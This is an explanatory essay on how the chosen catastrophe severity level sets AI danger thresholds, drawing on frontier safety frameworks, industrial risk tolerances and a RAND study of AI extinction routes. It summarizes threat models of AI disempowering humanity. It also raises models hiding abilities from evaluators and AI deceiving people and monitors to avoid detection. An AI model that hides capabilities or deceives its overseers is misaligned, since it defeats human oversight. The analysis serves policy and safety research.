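# How the Choice of Catastrophe Severity Sets the Danger Threshold for AI

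## What is a danger threshold, and where does severity enter it?

A danger threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a line past which a developer or government treats an AI system as too dangerous to build, release or run without further safeguards. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, sixteen companies committed to setting such thresholds (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Developers set them in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that specify which safeguards apply when a model has certain abilities. Some laws also set danger thresholds.

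In these documents, an AI system counts as dangerous only when it could cause harm of a certain size and kind, called its severity level. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice does harm, but nobody proposes to halt its training for that reason. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose the severity level, and developers and lawmakers have chosen different numbers. That choice helps determine how capable a system may become before anyone has to stop.

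### The useful-but-safe range

The danger threshold has to be placed with care because developers who stay far below it give up useful systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He wants AI systems to do much of the work of making AI safe: research on how to shape the motives of later systems, forecasts of risk, better cybersecurity, and help with agreements to slow down. Only fairly capable systems can do that work well, and they may be dangerous.

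Carlsmith's solution is a "sweet spot", a zone of development in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but do not have the option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures people have put in place. Such a zone is a useful-but-safe range, and its upper limit is the point at which a system becomes dangerous under the chosen definition.

The lower edge depends on the task, since a system might help negotiators reach a deal at a level of ability too low to be useful for research. The upper edge depends on the world as much as on the system. If software is harder to break into and vaccines arrive faster, a system needs more ability before it can disempower anyone. The definition also depends on a probability, which Carlsmith does not quantify. He explains in a note that a system lacks the option when no attempt would succeed with "non-trivial probability".

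He is not sure that the range exists. Systems may become able to take over by the time they can transform safety research, or even earlier. The range may also exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it in a few months. He calls the region above the upper limit the "spicy zone". Systems there could disempower humanity, so safety depends on them choosing not to, rather than on their being unable to. AI can still do useful work there.

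Carlsmith's range ends at disempowerment because his subject is loss of control. If the worry were instead that a terrorist might use the system to kill several thousand people with a known pathogen, the range would end at the point where the system could help with such an attack, even if it could not act on its own. A system that is an excellent tutor in laboratory virology but cannot carry out a plan without a human could be outside this range and still well inside Carlsmith's.

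One reader of the essay objected that capability is not a single quantity, so describing a level at which systems become dangerous oversimplifies. Carlsmith accepted this limitation to keep the model simple. That is reasonable when considering only one harm, but the objection is stronger when the severity level varies, because the ability to help with a pathogen and the ability to seize control may not be lower and higher points on the same scale.

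### Harm, probability and capability

People use "threshold" to mean three different things. A severity level is an amount of harm, such as a thousand deaths. A risk tolerance is the highest probability of that harm that someone will accept. A capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI system that triggers safeguards, a pause or a ban.

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as an amount of harm paired with a probability. Older industries have long used such pairs. The US aviation regulator asks that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that could kill many people, regulators more often set a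 series of pairs, which engineers plot as a curve of frequency against number of deaths. The curve sets limits on exceedance probability, the chance that harm reaches or exceeds a given size within a stated period.

The relation between the three can be written in one line. Let H be the harm that a system contributes to in a year, s the severity level, c the system's capability under a given set of safeguards, and t the risk tolerance. The system is below its upper limit as long as

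P(H ≥ s | c) ≤ t.

Severity enters as s, inside the probability. A definition of danger that names s without t, or t without s, leaves the limit undetermined.

Evaluators can test c, but they can only estimate the probability on the left, and they estimate it badly. A model's capability is an imperfect sign of risk because the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Training compute is a still weaker sign, which Koessler and colleagues would use only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding.

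They see arguments on both sides. If a company fixes a limit in advance, it is harder for it to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars also makes it possible to compare fields such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, where capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one than in the other without anyone noticing. But a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low estimates, and the estimates for AI are already poor. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

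### From deaths to an ability: a biological example

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its capability thresholds on the severe harm that a capability could cause. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A threat model then describes, step by step, how a capability could lead to a harm. In the biological threat model, people outside any government, with only basic training, get help from an AI model and carry out attacks with known agents more often than they otherwise would. OpenAI derives its "High" capability threshold from this threat model. An AI model reaches the threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It then needs safeguards against misuse before release.

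OpenAI names a different ability for a larger harm in the same field. Its "Critical" threshold concerns a new agent as dangerous as the worst on the US government's list, which could cause millions of deaths. A model reaches that threshold if it can enable an expert to develop such an agent, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without a human.

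The chain does not include a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0 per cent on the criterion that a company state its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because OpenAI's framework attaches no probability to any specific risk.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the missing step would work. Suppose a company will accept an added chance of 0.01 per cent a year that someone uses its model in an attack that kills at least a thousand people. Suppose also that five groups a year attempt a biological attack, and that one successful attack in fifty kills that many. If the model raises each group's chance of success by d, it adds about 5 × d × 1/50, or d/10, to the yearly chance of such an attack. To stay within 0.01 per cent, d can be at most 0.1 percentage points. The capability threshold is then the level of laboratory help that raises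 a group's chance of success by that much, and evaluators can try to measure it by comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it. Choosing a different severity level would change the one-in-fifty figure, and perhaps which groups to count.

None of these inputs is well known, which is the best reason for leaving the number out. But without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold is too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or defences may stop them.

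### Four severity levels

Most definitions of danger from AI fall at or near one of four levels. The lowest is mass-casualty harm, an event that kills or gravely injures from dozens to many thousands of people. OpenAI's "severe harm" is at this level.

Civilizational damage is harm that sets back the functioning of human society worldwide without ending it. The nearest scholarly notion is the global catastrophic risk, which Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely describe as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. By their account, a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if some region escapes unharmed, but one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion does not. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range between these examples vague. Later readers have tended to replace that range with a single cutoff.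 Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more" as the book's definition.

Ten million deaths is a low minimum for this level. Bostrom and Cirkovic list events that killed more, among them the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Human society kept functioning after each, though some places were terribly damaged. A reader who takes "civilizational" to mean the worldwide failure of food supply or government is thinking of a much larger catastrophe.

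Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Its extreme form is the disempowerment of humanity that Carlsmith describes.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom places such catastrophes on a chart with two axes, scope and severity. Scope ranges from one person to a region, the whole globe, and nearly all future generations. Severity, which he uses in the narrower sense of how badly each person fares, ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are in the far corner of the chart because they would be crushing for almost everyone who would ever live. His earlier chart, in *Existential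 Risks* (2002), stopped at the global scale. The 2013 chart adds future generations, so scope also includes how long a harm lasts.

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much worse the outcomes in that corner are than the rest. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 lives are at stake if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years. The argument assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones, which many moral philosophers deny.

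Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a lasting dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent, and considers a definition based on extinction alone too narrow because it would leave out a permanent worldwide tyranny. In all of these accounts, a catastrophe counts as existential largely because its harm is permanent.

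The four levels do not form a single scale. Three are measured in deaths, money or lost prospects, while loss of control describes the situation people and machines are in. It could begin without any deaths and then lead to a massacre, to extinction or, conceivably, to little harm. Civilizational damage could also occur without loss of control, for example if a group used an obedient AI system to release an engineered pandemic. Greaves allows that an AI takeover in which humanity dies out need not be an existential catastrophe, if the successors go on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. Ranking loss of control above ten million deaths and below extinction therefore requires a forecast of what would follow from it.

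### Two yardsticks

NotPetya was malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers at companies around the world. The usual damage estimate of about 10 billion dollars comes from a White House assessment, and nobody has tied mass deaths to the attack. It meets none of the four severity levels. The damage would have to be about twenty times larger to reach OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars, and 10 billion dollars is almost exactly the sum that Bostrom and Cirkovic give as too small for a global catastrophe. An AI system whose worst possible effect was another NotPetya every year would count as safe under all these definitions. OpenAI openly accepts this, having deliberately set a high bar, and deals with lesser harms by other means.

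COVID-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people as the mass-casualty level requires. Governments have reported about 7 million confirmed deaths to the World Health Organization, which is below Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million for a global catastrophe. But the WHO's own estimate for 2020 and 2021 alone is 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The excess figure is the better measure here because many countries tested few of the dying, and by that measure the pandemic was a global catastrophe. It also disrupted schools, trade and hospitals nearly everywhere for a time, so it belongs at the lower edge of civilizational damage. Greaves thinks it at least arguable that a pandemic's later educational, economic and cultural effects should count towards its scale, which would place COVID-19 somewhat above that lower edge. The pandemic involved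 no loss of control over an AI system, and it came nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

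## Does a more severe definition of danger raise or lower the limit?

A more severe definition can raise or lower the limit, because two effects work against each other. Larger harms are harder to cause. A definition that starts at ten million deaths leaves out systems that could help kill at most a few thousand people, so developers can build more capable systems before the label applies. But people will tolerate only a smaller chance of a larger harm, which lowers the limit. A town may accept a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a deadly explosion at the local chemical plant, while few people would accept the same chance of ten million deaths.

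The condition P(H ≥ s | c) ≤ t used one risk tolerance t for every harm. If tolerance depends on severity, t becomes a function t(s), and the upper limit is

c*(s) = the highest c for which P(H ≥ s | c) ≤ t(s).

An event that kills ten million people also kills a thousand, so the probability of at least ten million deaths can't be higher than the probability of at least a thousand. If tolerance stayed the same, a more severe definition could therefore only raise the limit or leave it unchanged. The limit falls only if tolerance falls faster than the probability of the harm.

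This matters for frontier safety frameworks that name a severity level but no probability. Anyone who applies such a framework has to decide what probability of harm to tolerate. If they use the same vague tolerance for every harm, such as "a realistic chance", choosing a worse harm will never lower the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose the exceedance probability falls as a power of severity:

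P(H ≥ s | c) = h(c) × s^(−α)

Here h(c) is the hazard, which grows with the system's capability, and α describes how quickly large harms become rarer than small ones. Suppose tolerance follows a power law as well, t(s) = k × s^(−β), where k is a constant and β describes how quickly tolerance shrinks. The system is within its limit as long as

h(c) ≤ k × s^(α − β).

The effect of the severity level on the limit depends only on the difference between α and β. A more severe definition permits more hazard if α is larger, less if β is larger, and the same amount if they are equal.

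If the severity level rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 deaths to 100,000, and α is 0.7, the exceedance probability falls about 25-fold, because 100^0.7 is about 25. The value of α is assumed, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to measure it from. If β is 1, people tolerate the larger harm 100 times less, and the permitted hazard shrinks to about a quarter of its earlier level. If β is 0.5, they tolerate it only 10 times less, and the permitted hazard grows about 2.5-fold.

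The faster hazard grows with capability, the less the choice of severity level moves the capability limit. If hazard doubled with each generation of models, β = 1, which cuts the allowed hazard to a quarter, would move the limit back by two generations, and β = 0.5 would move it forward by a little more than one. If hazard rose tenfold with each generation, β = 1 would move the limit back by only about six-tenths of a generation.

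When β = 1, the number of deaths multiplied by the tolerated probability stays the same, so a disaster with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. This rule gives large disasters no extra weight beyond their death toll, but in the example it still makes the limit stricter as severity rises. This is because when α is 0.7, large events account for most of the expected deaths, with each tenfold band of severity contributing about twice as many as the band below it. Someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths would therefore be stricter about the larger harm. If α were above 1, the same person would be more lenient about it.

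### Harms that need abilities of their own

A weakness of the smooth curve is that it implies any system that could help kill a thousand people also has some chance of causing extinction, and that the ratio between the two chances is the same for every system. Chemical engineers do not make a similar assumption about factories. British safety inspectors expect the operator of a hazardous site to estimate the most people an accident there could kill, and the site's curve drops to zero beyond that number.

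AI systems may have similar ceilings. If extinction requires abilities that lesser harms do not (a later section compares them), its probability stays near zero until a system has those abilities, however good the system becomes at helping with smaller attacks. The probability may then rise abruptly. In an invented example, a system lacking one necessary ability has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of causing extinction, and its successor, which has that ability, has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Every tolerance between those two figures puts the limit in the same place, just before the last ability appears. The value of β then hardly matters, and defining danger as extinction raises the limit far above the point at which a system could help with a mass-casualty attack.

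This is the best argument that a more severe definition loosens the limit, but it depends on the abilities being separate. If people could cause extinction by releasing an engineered pathogen, help with pathogens would count towards both harms, and part of the gradual rise in risk would return. An abrupt rise also leaves little room for error. Stopping one step too late on a gradual curve makes the risk slightly higher than the developer intended, but in the invented case it makes the risk ten million times higher. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, which would put the working limit some distance below the point where the last ability appears.

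### How other industries set tolerance

Nobody has measured α for AI, but regulators in other fields have had to choose something like β. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year at a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex beside a housing estate.

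The figure comes from HSE's assessment of the danger that industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what one government would tolerate around one group of plants. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

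Extending one point to a curve requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, drew a line through the point with a slope of −1, which corresponds to β = 1. It put the boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk a hundred times lower. It also noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. Crossing the line did not automatically stop an activity, and HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce risk reductions where the only concern was the number of people who might die together.

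Dutch regulators have used a steeper line. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit for 10 × N deaths is 10^-5/N² a year. *Flood risk evaluation*, a course text, gives an equivalent Dutch criterion for industrial sites, one in a thousand divided by the square of the number of deaths. Under this rule β is 2, so an event that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The course text attributes the slope to public aversion to large death tolls and calls a slope of 1 risk neutral. In the worked example, β = 2 would cut the permitted hazard to about one four-hundredth.

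The table extends both lines far beyond the accidents for which regulators drew them.

| Deaths in one event | British point extended at slope −1 (yearly chance) | Dutch line at slope −2 (yearly chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10^17 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 10^12 | about 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

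Engineers check an installation against the whole limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that the curve calculated for a system should not exceed that line. A curve with α = 0.7 is flatter than either line in the table, so as hazard grows it will cross at the largest death toll first. A line with β = 0.5 is flatter than the curve, so the curve would cross it at the smallest death toll first. The slopes also determine which severity level limits a developer who has to satisfy several at once.

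The American aviation standard limits failures that rule out a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours from each source. It defines severity by the type of failure rather than by a number of deaths. Because the limit is per flight-hour, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year could have one such failure from each source every hundred years and still meet the standard. An equivalent rule for AI might set a limit per model or per million hours of use, and the total risk would then grow with the industry.

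The scope of a limit can matter as much as its number. American regulators once limited three dangers of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk hardly changed, since the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million. If ten AI companies each accept a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of the same catastrophe, the public faces a yearly chance of about one in 10,000.

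Regulators also disagree widely about the height of the line. Koessler and colleagues found that, for 1,000 deaths, the unacceptable level is one in 10,000 a year under a British standard for transporting dangerous substances and one in a billion under a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels, a difference of a factor of 100,000. In the worked example, changing β from 0.5 to 1 changed the permitted hazard only tenfold. An AI developer who borrows a tolerance from another industry therefore has to justify the choice of industry as well as the slope.

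### What researchers proposed for AI in 2024

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) nevertheless recommended borrowing. They compared the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, with British government guidance. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as destruction on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, with an AI model as its direct and necessary cause.

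The IAPS researchers wanted a probability attached to that harm. They drew on a survey in which the highest yearly probabilities tolerated for events with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion. HSE set the most lenient figure in 1991 and later cut it tenfold. The strictest came from Czech rules for hazardous facilities and may be unrealistic for many of those facilities. The researchers tentatively suggested that a model should reach ASL-4 when its yearly risk of such an event, before any safeguards, exceeds a figure chosen from that range. ASL-3 would begin at a hundredth of that figure.

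They also wanted a proportionally lower tolerance for events with 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths, which means β is about 1. With α = 0.7, their proposal would make the limit stricter as the severity level rose.

Their main criticism was that Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 criterion for misuse was relative. A model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI equalled the risk from everything else. One estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without AI, above 1 per cent. On that estimate, the risk from AI could grow to a hundred times the most lenient tolerance in the survey before ASL-4 applied. The limit would also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If other advances in biotechnology raised the ordinary risk to 10 per cent a year,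 the risk from AI would have to reach 10 per cent as well.

Koessler and colleagues agreed that a tolerance should refer to the absolute increase in risk, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They gave no figure for AI and preferred that regulators set one, because a company has weaker incentives to protect people outside it. They doubted that copying tolerances from other industries would be enough, because AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. A regulator might therefore have to weigh harms and benefits directly, as maritime regulators have tried to do. Those regulators used company revenue to estimate the benefit of aviation per death, then applied the ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

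They also noticed a problem with measuring only the increase in risk. If a company counts the risk from its competitors' expected systems as background risk, its own contribution looks small. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's framework of 2025, described earlier, still stated its severity level without a probability. For that company at least, β remains undefined.

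### Why nobody can demonstrate one in a trillion

The borrowed lines stop being usable at the bottom row of the table. At a slope of −1, the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly probability always equals 50/5,000, or 0.01. For eight billion deaths, this gives a tolerance of about one in a trillion a year. A developer who adopted that figure would need an argument that the model's yearly chance of causing extinction is even lower.

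Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument would not be enough. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

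A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

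Particle colliders offer the closest precedent, because critics feared that they might destroy the Earth. One study concluded that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

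The argument had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but observers exist only where a planet has survived, so nobody could have observed anything else. The collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected bound was below one in 10^12 a year, which would just satisfy the British line extended to eight billion deaths. But that bound also depends on an argument that involves a complicated model of how planets form.

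Physicists have offered even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. An estimate that small is almost useless as a measure of the real risk, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger.

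When an argument puts the danger at one in a billion, practically any correction is upwards, because there is almost no room below that estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that with ordinary probabilities, a flawed argument could equally have overstated the danger. People can reliably calculate the small odds of winning a lottery because they know how it works, but small probabilities are harder to estimate where nobody understands the mechanism that well.

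A safety argument about AI is probably more likely to contain a flaw than one about colliders. An argument that a model cannot cause extinction would rest largely on tests showing that it lacks some necessary ability. Anderson-Samways and colleagues note that such tests often show examples of what a model can do rather than the most it can do. Changing only the wording of a prompt can improve results. For example, researchers got better answers from a language model by offering it a $300,000 tip. Future models might also have incentives to hide abilities from evaluators.

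Suppose, with invented figures, that the tests wrongly clear one model in a hundred, and that a wrongly cleared model has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction. The yearly chance of extinction is then one in a million, about 800,000 times the extended British tolerance. Even if the true probability stays near zero until a model has the necessary abilities, as described earlier, the developer cannot show that it is below one in a million. On the British line, the tolerance falls to one in a million at 10,000 deaths. A safety argument of this quality would therefore fail for any larger harm, and a more severe definition would only make it fail by a wider margin.

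Using several independent arguments can make a safety case more reliable. The Large Hadron Collider analysis had three layers: that black holes would evaporate; that if they did not, they could not shed their electric charge; and that if they could, old stars would show damage that astronomers do not see. Each layer covers some of the cases in which another fails. If three fully independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. Full independence is hard to get with AI, because a model that hid its abilities could invalidate several tests at once.

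Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any activity by claiming a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that doing nothing is also a choice, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates.

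That reply answers the charge of absurdity, but it does not justify the one-in-a-trillion tolerance. Taken literally, that tolerance would rule out any system for which someone could describe a plausible route to extinction, including systems that might reduce other dangers. A developer could instead accept a larger probability, which requires weighing extinction risk against benefits, or set the limit at an earlier ability to leave a margin. Either choice puts the limit in a different place than the British line would.

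## What must an AI system be able to do to cause each level of harm?

A developer who wants to leave a margin by stopping at an earlier ability has to know which abilities come earlier. To cause mass casualties, an AI system mainly has to help people do things that experts can already do. To cause civilizational damage, it has to help with things that nobody has done. To cause extinction, it probably has to keep working after most of the people who maintain it have died.

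### Mass casualties

The smallest events at this level may require little ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median AI expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 70 per cent, and the general public gave 35 per cent. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A mediocre system could make such an error if a grid operator relied on it, so no capability threshold would identify the danger.

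Capability thresholds work better where someone misuses a capable model. Experts have already worked out how to make known biological and chemical agents and what those agents do. A novice mostly lacks practical skill, such as recognising why a step has failed. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it makes up for enough of that lack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar threshold, but the model must significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to deploy a weapon as well as to make or obtain one. A model that helped only with making a weapon could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

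At either threshold, the model increases the number of people who can carry out an attack. It need not make any single attack deadlier than an expert could.

OpenAI describes the lower cyber threshold in a similar way. A model reaches it by removing today's limits on the scale of attacks, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. This leads to more attacks of existing kinds, and defenders may no longer keep up. OpenAI gives no death toll for this threshold. If OpenAI counts attacks together, about twenty as costly as NotPetya could reach its severity level through financial damage long before they killed thousands of people.

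### Civilizational damage

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" thresholds for threats with no ready precedent. In biology, this means a new agent, which OpenAI associates with "millions of deaths" and expects society to have few safeguards against. A known agent may already have a vaccine, a treatment or at least a test, but work on these for a new agent would begin only after the outbreak.

Novelty also changes whom the model has to help. A team making something new has no proven method to follow, so it must design the agent, test it and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI therefore refers to helping an expert. Anthropic's more specific threshold for novel weapons applies when a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The model has to cover every stage from design to dissemination,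 and its help is measured against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic means weapons with effects at least comparable to COVID-19's, which puts this threshold at the lower end of civilizational damage. OpenAI's "millions" could be somewhat fewer than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe.

A model can also reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by making a biological threat without a human, even if the threat is not novel. An attacker with such a model would no longer need to recruit skilled helpers who might refuse or report the plan.

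For cyberattacks, the corresponding step is from many separate attacks to attacks on many critical systems at once. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies against such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI expects that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, but again does not specify a number of deaths.

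Breadth matters because societies survive the failure of one system by relying on others. A hospital that loses mains power runs on generators, and the generators need fuel deliveries, which need working pumps, phones and payments. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has examined a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power. An attacker in that position could disable the backups too. But deaths on a civilizational scale would probably require the outage to last for weeks or months while engineers tried to repair it. The attacker would then also need to be able to keep systems down despite the repairs, an ability OpenAI does not include in the threshold.

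### The RAND extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

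They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

The study did not find a way for nuclear war to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. Strikes on the places with the most fuel to burn would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three ways AI might start such a war: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it might break into the command systems. All three would use the same arsenal, so a more capable system would not turn the war into an extinction unless it could also add to the stock of weapons.

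The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 per cent of people, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to reach and kill them while the people who run power stations and data centres were also dying. The researchers could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

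The clearest counterexample came from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. The RAND researchers called geoengineering with the stronger gases a "true extinction threat", although they found it unclear what AI would contribute. AI would presumably organise the manufacture and hide it from international monitors.

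According to the study, an AI system would need four things for any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection.

Vermeer argues that the attempt would fail if any one of the four were missing. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

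The objective of causing extinction is not an ability, and a person might supply it, so a developer can't safely base a limit on its absence. Of the other three requirements, a system could already need deception and physical control for a civilizational attack. Operating without human maintainers is most clearly specific to extinction, because a pandemic can kill hundreds of millions of people without any follow-up, even if the attacker's computers fail the day after its release.

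The study is an imperfect guide to where the limit lies because its main findings treat each route separately. The researchers noted that a combination could be easier. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

An AI system also may not need to aim for extinction to cause it. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that extinction could be a side effect, for instance if a system lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. RAND's routes require intent because they involve hiding the work and hunting down survivors. The oxygen example involves neither, but it requires a much more powerful system, one that could change the whole atmosphere without anyone being able to stop it.

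### Taking control first

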